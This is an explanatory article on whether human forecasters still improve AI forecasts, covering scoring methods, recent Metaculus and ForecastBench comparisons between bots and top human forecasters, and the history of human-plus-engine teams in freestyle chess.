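# Human-plus-AI forecasting teams: whether human experts still add value once models forecast well

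## What is a human-plus-AI forecasting team, and how is its value measured?

A human-plus-AI forecasting team is any arrangement in which a person's judgement and a computer's forecast both affect the final probability given to a future event. The computer's forecast usually comes from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, with search tools and a fixed procedure for turning what it finds into a probability. The person may be a hobbyist, a forecaster with a long record of accuracy, or a specialist in the subject. For years the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than any such program, but the two are now about level. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus outscored the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. It is therefore no longer obvious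 that adding a person makes a forecast better, and testing whether it does requires care in choosing what to measure.

### Probability forecasts and calibration

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to a statement whose truth will later be known. It uses a number because words are too vague. At a conference covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that an expert's "distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, which makes it very hard to show that the expert was wrong.

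The statement has to be precise too. In spring 2026 Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March. Each such question comes with resolution criteria, a text that fixes in advance what will count as a yes. The question resolves when the organisers record the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and until then nobody can score a forecast on it. (Tournaments also have multiple-choice questions and numeric ones, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Yes/no questions are enough to explain the ideas here.)

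Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% chance, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast was not necessarily bad if the event didn't happen. The usual check is to sort past forecasts into bins by probability and compare the forecasts in each bin with the share of events that happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did this with 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

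A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. They lack what statisticians call resolution (unrelated to the resolution of a question), which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

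### The Brier score

Brier's paper also proposed a single number that covers both qualities. For yes/no questions, the Brier score is now usually calculated as the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. Statisticians call the score "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

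MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows how the average splits into parts:

Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + miscalibration

Here f is the share of events that happened, so f(1 − f) depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the bins lie from f, and miscalibration measures how far the forecasts in each bin lie from its frequency. In an example from Brier's paper, with ten forecasts and three rainy occasions, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on today's scale, and the actual forecasts scored less than half of that.

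Suppose an AI forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and a person gives it 85%. If the event happens, the AI forecaster scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 and the person scores (1 − 0.85)² = 0.0225, so the person looks four times as accurate. If it doesn't happen, the AI forecaster scores 0.49 and the person scores 0.7225, so the person looks about 50% worse.

Neither outcome shows who judged the event better. If 70 of a hundred events like this one happen, the person beats the AI forecaster on those 70 but still finishes with the worse average, 0.2325 against 0.21, because the person's disadvantage on each event that doesn't happen is much larger than their advantage on each event that does. On any single question, the worse forecaster has a 70% chance of getting the better score. Raising the forecast from 70% to 85% improves the expected score only if events like this one happen more than 77.5%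 of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

It can take hundreds of questions to distinguish skill from luck. MacKay considers a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on events that are really coin flips. This forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true odds over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. For two ordinary forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by ten points, MacKay would want a gap of more than 0.02 in average score over 100 questions before ruling out equal ability.

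A human-plus-AI team's gain over the AI alone can be hard to detect, because a person who starts from an AI forecast may move it only a few points. If the typical change is five points and every change lands exactly on the true probability, the average score improves by 0.0025 (the square of 0.05). By MacKay's bound on the noise, it can take 1,600 questions for a gain that small to be two standard deviations above zero. The spring 2026 contest between Metaculus's professionals and the AI forecasters had 99 questions.

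Comparing only tournament winners adds another problem. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), David Aldous modelled a large field of contestants and found that the winner could easily be only the 100th or 200th best forecaster among them. So even if the top-scoring bot beats the top-scoring human, that is weak evidence that bots forecast better.

Scores on different sets of questions also can't be compared directly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a figure like 85% correct means little when the questions might be as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters can only be ranked relative to each other, on the same questions. Metaculus does this with a head-to-head score, which measures how far one forecaster or team outscored another on the questions they share. A score of zero means they did equally well.

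### Which humans?

Writers on this subject tend to use "experts", "superforecasters" and "professionals" interchangeably, and they often use evidence about one group to support claims about another.

Superforecasters are generalists whom Tetlock and colleagues identified as the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock says they are distinguished by habits such as thinking in probabilities, updating on new evidence and committing to numbers, rather than by inside knowledge. Their reputation rests largely on the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's combined forecasts beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25–30%. "Superforecaster" is now also a trademark, and the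 company Good Judgment considers people for the title only after they have forecast at least 100 questions on its public site.

Pro Forecasters are people whom Metaculus selects and pays based on their record on its platform. Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* to treating them as superforecasters, because he describes superforecasting as a trained, team-based process and not a synonym for being good at forecasting. Metaculus replied that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions, that the median Pro has over 900, and that all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform's forecasters. Judging by these figures, the Pros' records look at least as demanding as those of superforecasters. Still, applying a result about Pros to superforecasters requires assuming that it holds for both groups.

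Domain experts, such as epidemiologists or Russia analysts, have professional knowledge of a question's subject but may never have had a forecast scored. Forecasting ability shows up in a track record, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes that record as fairly stable, with people who have been accurate tending to stay accurate. Some projects keep the two roles separate. When Metaculus forecast respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency's staff supplied expert input and Pros made and updated the forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) likewise lists expert, community and AI probabilities separately. This separation is good practice because generalist forecasters are not always more accurate than experts. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have sometimes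 out-predicted superforecasters on the future of AI. A tie between Pros and AI forecasters therefore does not show whether a specialist could improve on either.

### What an AI forecaster consists of

The AI forecaster is a general-purpose language model to which the builder adds search tools, a procedure, and usually some way of averaging several attempts. The procedure can be simple. Metaculus gives its in-house bots a standard prompt containing the question, the resolution criteria, a summary of recent news and today's date. The model must first write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. After a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly, it gives its probability.

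Commercial systems do more research. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system split the work among several subordinate copies of the model, cited 212 sources, and estimated 7%. This took five minutes and cost $8. A competitor's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%.

The same model can give different answers to the same question, and taking the mean or median of several runs reduces the noise. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots and found that they combined between 2 and 54 predictions per question. Using more predictions was not reliably better. The bot that used 54 was among the less competitive in the group, and another builder did decently with a single model. Metaculus compared 33 features of competing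 bots with their scores and found no link that held up after correcting for the number of features tested. The scaffolding as a whole does seem to matter, since Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

An AI forecaster described as working "alone" may still use human judgement. Several of the builders interviewed had their bots start from the forecast of the platform's human crowd, until the platform switched that off, and some still start from prediction-market prices. Such a bot is already a human-plus-AI team in the sense used here. An experiment that uses it as the AI-only baseline will tend to understate what humans contribute, because both sides of the comparison include some of their information.

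### Three ways to build the team

A person can consult the AI forecaster, weigh its output alongside other information, and choose the final number. If someone leans towards 85%, reads the AI's case for 70% and settles on 80%, only the 80% is recorded. Researchers can't work out what the person and the AI each contributed unless they also collected the person's earlier estimate and ran the AI forecaster by itself.

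A person can instead review a finished AI forecast, which stands unless the reviewer overrides it. This suits cases where the program is usually sound but occasionally makes a silly mistake. One builder told Dhawka and colleagues about a bot that took a date like "May 25" to be in a previous year, so it treated an upcoming event as past. Review leaves a record of both the original and the changed number, which makes it easy to check later whether the changes helped.

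The person and the AI can also forecast separately, with a formula combining their forecasts. A simple average of 70% and 85% is 77.5%, which has a Brier score of about 0.05 if the event happens and 0.60 if it doesn't. Metaculus uses the median to combine individual yes/no forecasts into a team forecast. Other formulas give one member more weight, and whether that helps depends on how the members' errors are related. Since the person never sees the AI's number, a researcher can recompute the combined forecast with the human weight set to zero.

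*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on many kinds of tasks. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

### Three comparisons

One can compare the human with the AI, the team with the human, or the team with the AI. Reports that "AI plus human works better" often leave out which of these they mean, and the answers can point in opposite directions. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same interface and the same pool of participants for different tasks, among them spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. Neither is forecasting, but the accuracy figures make the point very clearly:

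| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the team beat the person by 14 points, but the AI alone beat the team by four. A study that compared the team only with the person would have reported a success, even though the AI did better without the person. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over the human alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both the human alone and the AI alone "synergy". Augmentation is worth measuring if the law or common prudence requires a human decision anyway, but it isn't evidence that the human adds accuracy, since a person who copied the AI's answers every time would show it too.

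Comparing the person with the AI also doesn't show whether the person adds value. On the bird pictures, the AI scored eight points lower than the person, but adding it still raised the result nine points above the person's own score. A weaker partner can help if it is right where the stronger one is wrong. So a person who loses to an AI forecaster in a tournament might still improve its forecasts, and one who ties with it might not. Only comparing the team with the AI alone isolates the effect of adding a person, so "adds value" here means that the team beats the AI alone.

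Researchers have rarely made this comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The tasks were general, not specific to forecasting. Teams beat humans alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects came with a score for the AI alone, and in those the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the studies with an AI-alone score may differ from the rest in other ways.

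Hatch asks that contests between humans and AI use the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules. A fair comparison between a team and its own AI member needs the same conditions. Timing is the easiest to get wrong. If the program makes its forecast on Monday and the reviewer changes it on Thursday, the reviewer has had three more days of news, so the revised forecast should be compared with a new run of the same program on Thursday.

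## How do AI forecasters now compare with the best human forecasters?

The best AI forecasters and the best human forecasters now score about the same on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from three sources: a contest between Metaculus's Pros and its strongest bots, the ForecastBench benchmark, and the Metaculus Cup, which is an open tournament. Their results differ on which group is slightly ahead, and none has enough questions to settle it.

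### Ten Pros against ten bots

The contest is part of FutureEval, Metaculus's programme for testing AI forecasters. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, in which Metaculus released questions to 173 bots between January and April. The bots had an hour and a half to answer each question. Metaculus also gave about a third of the questions, chosen at random, to ten Pros, who had three days for each. The bots answered at the end of those three days, so both groups could use nearly the same news. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but the Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

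Metaculus chose the ten members of the bot team by their scores on the questions the Pros did not get. If it had used the shared questions, some bots would have made the team because they were lucky on those questions, and the team would have looked better than it was.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

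In an example Metaculus gives from early 2025, the Pros put the chance that Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl at 78%, partly because he had gone in the two previous years, and the bots put it at 20%. He did not attend, so the bots had put 80% on the true outcome and the Pros 22%. That difference gives the bots 100 × ln(0.80/0.22), or about 129 points. Over a season of 99 questions, one result like that moves the average by 1.3 points.

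Wilson gives the bot team's average for every season with a Pro comparison. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6, worked out from p = 0.935 |

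On yes/no questions, the bots would score −20 by giving 57% to outcomes that the Pros gave 70%. They would get the spring score of −1.25 by giving those outcomes 69%.

The bots clearly improved between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. Their gap with the Pros narrowed by almost 19 points, about four times the standard error of the change. The further change from spring to summer is well within the range expected from chance (p = 0.784). Some of the narrowing may have come from the questions rather than the bots, because any gap shrinks in a season when everyone is close to the right answer. The spread of scores on single questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 in spring 2026, which could mean that the questions left less room for disagreement or that the bots had started to forecast more like the Pros.

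In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the averages nearly matched. Winning more questions does not show who judged better. The bots outscored the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes/no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Wilson advises against giving these differences much weight because there were only 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions.

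### Why individual Pros rank higher than individual bots

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and the bots individually on the shared questions, and the Pros look stronger in that ranking. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four.

Nine of the ten Pros outranked every bot, yet the two teams almost tied, probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more. Pros could read each other's forecasts and arguments before settling on a number, so each Pro's forecast already contained some of the group's information. The bots had no such discussion. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

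The individual ranking also depends on total points, which penalises bots that skip questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th in spring because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions, although it averaged more points per question than six of the ten Pros.

Adding more bots does not keep improving the forecasts. In summer the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the selected team had done in 2024. The near-tie therefore applies to a small group of bots with good records. A randomly chosen bot would probably forecast worse than the Pros.

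### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The most widely quoted claim of parity comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions and is open to anyone's AI forecaster. The institute reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first among them, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

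Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half, "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill. They more often need judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before, both of which language models do very well.

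AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. Cassi's system and, at about the same time, an anonymous entry were the first models to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute said the results are more consistent with AI systems matching the superforecasters than with beating them, because many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

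This happened sooner than most forecasters expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark's human baseline by 2028, and the median expert thought it would do so by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many respondents also doubted that such a win would mean much. One said that with so many AI entries, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

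### Objections to the human baseline

ForecastBench's human forecasts are old. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, counts 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems have answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for the difficulty of each question set. It acknowledges that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

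For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the market's own error. The superforecasters' score is therefore the margin by which they beat the markets of July 2024, and Cassi's is the margin by which it beat more recent markets. These margins are comparable only if markets are still about as hard to beat as they were in 2024. If traders have become more accurate since then, perhaps because they use AI, an equal margin would take more skill today.

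Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the parity claim, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable because superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also cites randomised trials from Tetlock's original project in which teams consistently beat individuals.

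A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint about an earlier round of results, that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

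FutureEval helps to judge these objections because its human forecasts are new each season and its Pros talk to each other. The bots still came very close to the Pros, so an outdated baseline and a lack of teamwork can't fully explain the ForecastBench result. FutureEval doesn't resolve the objection about updating, because three days leave little time for revision, and Good Judgment is right that a contest made up of short-term questions limits the conclusions. The company would like to see a competition with a range of time horizons, in which forecasters keep revising and decision makers choose the topics, but nobody has run one at the scale needed.

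Good Judgment also cited FutureEval as evidence that the Pros led "by a large margin". That was true of the results available in July, but Metaculus did not publish the spring scores until September.

Good Judgment's most specific evidence comes from a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The company reports that an AI forecaster did about as well as the market, and that its written reasoning relied heavily on market-based trackers, while Superforecasters did better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, Superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

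This test is interesting, but it covers only a little more than a dozen decisions because the Federal Reserve decides on rates eight times a year. Raising a forecast from 90% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 if the event happens. If the event had not happened, the same change would have worsened the score by 0.19.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. By early December it had published no results from the round.

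### What a score on market questions measures

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculates the score a forecaster would earn by repeating that number.

The calculation starts from the difference between a forecaster's Brier score and the market's. On the 57 market questions that have resolved from the superforecasters' round, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003:

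0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

A negative number means that the forecaster beat the market. To get the published figure, the institute adds the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions (0.0769 in August 2026) and converts the sum to a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100:

(1 − √0.0596) × 100 ≈ 75.6

The market's score in this calculation uses the price on the day forecasts are due. The price shown to forecasters is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767. A forecaster who always copied the older price would score 70.9, slightly below the market. Dominus calls this score the copier line. The superforecasters score 4.7 points above the line and Cassi 5.7, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries are at or below it.

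Most of a typical model's score on these questions comes from the price. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price. The institute had earlier reported a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, and the prices it saw, a figure Good Judgment cites in its reply.

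This does not show that the leading systems copy market prices. Cassi scored well above the line, and a forecast close to the market price may come from independent reasoning. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed "about right". The analysis does change what parity on market questions means, because Cassi and the superforecasters each started with a good forecast and modestly improved on it. The superforecasters' improvement is also a small piece of evidence that people can improve on a forecast they are shown, although these forecasts came from a market rather than an AI.

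Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price on the due date, a slightly harder standard than the price shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Before the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) looked better by a clear margin.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had already singled them out. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the baseline since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi in July because it topped the leaderboard, so its selection depended on largely the same results that Dominus then tested. Its true edge is probably somewhat smaller than the measured one.

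To check whether the superforecasters had an easier mix of questions, Dominus reweighted their questions to match the full pool. Their margin barely changed, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The mix could matter because forecasters tend to gain most on the market when its price is near 50%, and about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

Published scores from different dates are not comparable. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. In August they trailed Cassi 75.6 to 76.6. The change in ranking is real, but the superforecasters' forecasts were the same on both dates. Their score fell because the market's average error across the pool had risen, which lowers every forecaster's score.

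### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and bots answer the same set of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten reported that humans finished first and second in the spring 2026 cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the unfinished summer cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places.

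The cup is good evidence that bots can compete with strong human forecasters on new questions, but poor evidence about which side is better on average. With only fifty questions, luck can greatly affect the rankings, and the top places also depend on how many capable bots and people enter. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and had written a year earlier that language models could not match the best humans, describes such tournaments as "more like exhibition results". Metaculus (2026) opened the next cup on 28 August, and it runs until 1 January 2027.

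De Neufville also says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If so, some of the "human" entries in the cup are human-plus-AI teams, and the same may be true of the Pros. A tie would then suggest that a person with some help from AI does about as well as a specialised AI forecaster working alone. But nobody recorded who used which tools, so these results can't show whether people add value. The superforecasters of July 2024 had much weaker models to consult, which is one advantage of the old baseline.

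In November, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, based on ForecastBench and the cup. He does not extend this conclusion to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and they were working on a new test.

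### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

The summer FutureEval result had a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equal. A large p-value can come from two teams that are very similar or from a test too small to tell them apart.

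The spring interval includes both a Pro lead of almost five points and a bot lead of more than two. The summer average is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence than the spring result that Pros and bots are equal.

To show that two teams are practically equal, researchers choose in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. The spring result would just pass with a limit of five points either way but fail with a limit of three, while the summer result would fail with either. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, puts the bots about one point behind, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. At the low end of that interval, the bots would be giving about 67% to outcomes that the Pros gave 70%.

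The ForecastBench comparison has the same problem. The institute's one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The xAI and Google DeepMind values are weak evidence that the superforecasters were still more accurate than those systems. Because the superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions, their true edge over the market could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.035 in Brier score. A system with half their measured edge would be statistically indistinguishable from them on those questions.

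More questions would narrow the range slowly. If scores stayed as noisy as they were in spring 2026, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions before a true gap of one point would be two standard errors from zero. At 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than four years, and different bots would be competing by then.

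## What happened to human-plus-computer teams in chess?

If people and AI forecasters do equally well alone, they might still do better together. The best-known reason to think so comes from chess. People working with chess programs kept winning tournaments for several years after the programs became too strong for any person to beat. Chess players call these programs engines, and they call a person who uses engines during a game a centaur.

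### Kasparov's experiment in León

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players used computers. Kasparov writes in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books* that each player had a PC with a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. He called the format Advanced Chess and hoped it would produce the best chess ever played, because the programs would catch tactical blunders and leave the players free to think about strategy.

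The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded that using computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, although ten games across two matches is a small sample. At most, the match could show that computers narrowed the gap between two players. It couldn't show whether the players added anything to the computers, because neither man played against an engine alone.

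Equal access to computers didn't always make players equal. Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the following year's match, and The Independent noted how comfortable Anand was with the software. Polhill (1998), in the newspaper column *Chess*, called the earlier León match "utterly futile" and thought the only decent chess came in the five-minute play-off, which Kasparov won without a computer.

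### Two amateurs beat the grandmasters

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of players and computers. Two Hydra machines, purpose-built chess computers with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winning team, ZackS, as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the event. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

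Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mainly two engines, Shredder and Fritz. For each move they picked a few candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They explored different lines separately, then examined promising ones together and compared the engines' evaluations. They had studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position. They also tried to anticipate consequences that an engine misses because they lie beyond its search depth, a limitation called the "horizon effect".

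Cramton and Stephen didn't always follow the engines. At move 23 in the third game of the final, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The pair moved their queen instead, because they thought their opponent would then have to misplace his queen to advance his central pawns. Their win in that game decided the match, since the other three were draws. Preparation also helped, as Stephen had tried out the opening in hundreds of practice games on Playchess.

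Kasparov concluded from the tournament that a "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. This claim made the tournament famous outside chess, but the evidence for it is thin. A single win decided the final. Cramton and Stephen were weak players, but they knew a great deal about engines, so the result doesn't show that anyone with a good procedure could have done the same.

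The later events in the series also fit the formula less well. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reported that a team driven by Hydra won the second event, less than a year after the Hydra machines had failed in the first. Vasik Rajlich, an international master who wrote the engine Rybka, won the third and sixth events, the sixth with his wife Iweta, also an international master. Computing power and chess skill evidently still mattered.

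### Did people still improve on the engines?

In June 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, came first in a qualifier with 112 participants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It finished sixth in the final, which the Rajlichs won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who directed later freestyle events, gave an explanation that fits these results. Looking back on the tournaments of 2005 to 2008, he wrote that centaurs (human-plus-computer teams) did best when they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare, and had less of an edge in large open events where players learned their pairings at short notice.

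Tournament results are a noisy measure, so Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, graded the moves instead. For the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used the 2013 engine Stockfish 4 to check 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by engines alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have supplied about half of the top performances. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's. But they took slightly less than half when the ranking used average error, which measures how much each move worsened the position according to Stockfish's evaluation.

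The second measure is probably better for judging whether people helped. A team that compares several engines will tend to choose moves that most of them favor, and another engine is then likely to choose the same moves, whether or not they are better. Regan acknowledged that an earlier version of the study had a similar problem, because he had graded the games with Rybka 3 and many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka.

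The economist Tyler Cowen relied on Regan's earlier results in his book *Average Is Over*, which presented freestyle chess as a model for work with machines. By the end of 2013 he was less sure that the model would last. His Marginal Revolution post *What are humans still good for?* (2013) summarised a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts. Some of them thought that people still added something at a day per move, but no longer did at 90 minutes a game. At a minute per game, people had added nothing for some time. Cowen wrote that people might end up with "zero marginal product", or even a negative one, because a person who can't improve on the engine can still make mistakes.

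A tournament that began the following February provides the best data on the question. Thirty invited players met in the Freestyle Battle 2014, at 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round they could choose to play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted the games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the 29 rounds:

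| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic (private engine) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs won 53.5 points to 42.5, which is about 1.8 standard errors above an even score. Some of that lead came from playing White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. Giving both colours equal weight reduces the centaurs' score to about 54%, or 1.5 standard errors above even. They were probably a little stronger, but chance could explain the whole difference.

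Even if the centaurs had clearly outscored the engines, the result wouldn't have shown how much the people added. Centaurs typically used two PCs for analysis, and many consulted several engines, while an engine playing alone had only its own calculations. A fair test would have run each centaur's computers without the person. Hardware could also favour the engines. Cryptic, which scored evenly against the centaurs, ran on unusually powerful machines.

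Nickel's account of how centaurs won suggests that much of their advantage came from preparation. They scored 20 of their 24 wins with White, and he concluded that their edge almost disappeared when they gained no advantage from the opening. The runner-up, Alvin Alcala, prepared specifically for opponents who let an engine play automatically, which made their moves predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* includes a game in which he chose his third move because he thought it gave him better winning chances against an engine.

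People also lost points for their teams. The participant who played as Ozymandias wrote in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* that missed games and human mistakes had noticeably affected the final standings. Nickel describes a game in which he thought Erdogan Günes had "too much faith in the engines". Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check, but his engines rated it as no better than a draw, and he played a rook move that led to an equal ending. His opponent, who was running a different engine, Komodo, saw the winning idea while Günes was still thinking. In Nickel's later tests, Stockfish found the move in three minutes, but Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the alternatives.

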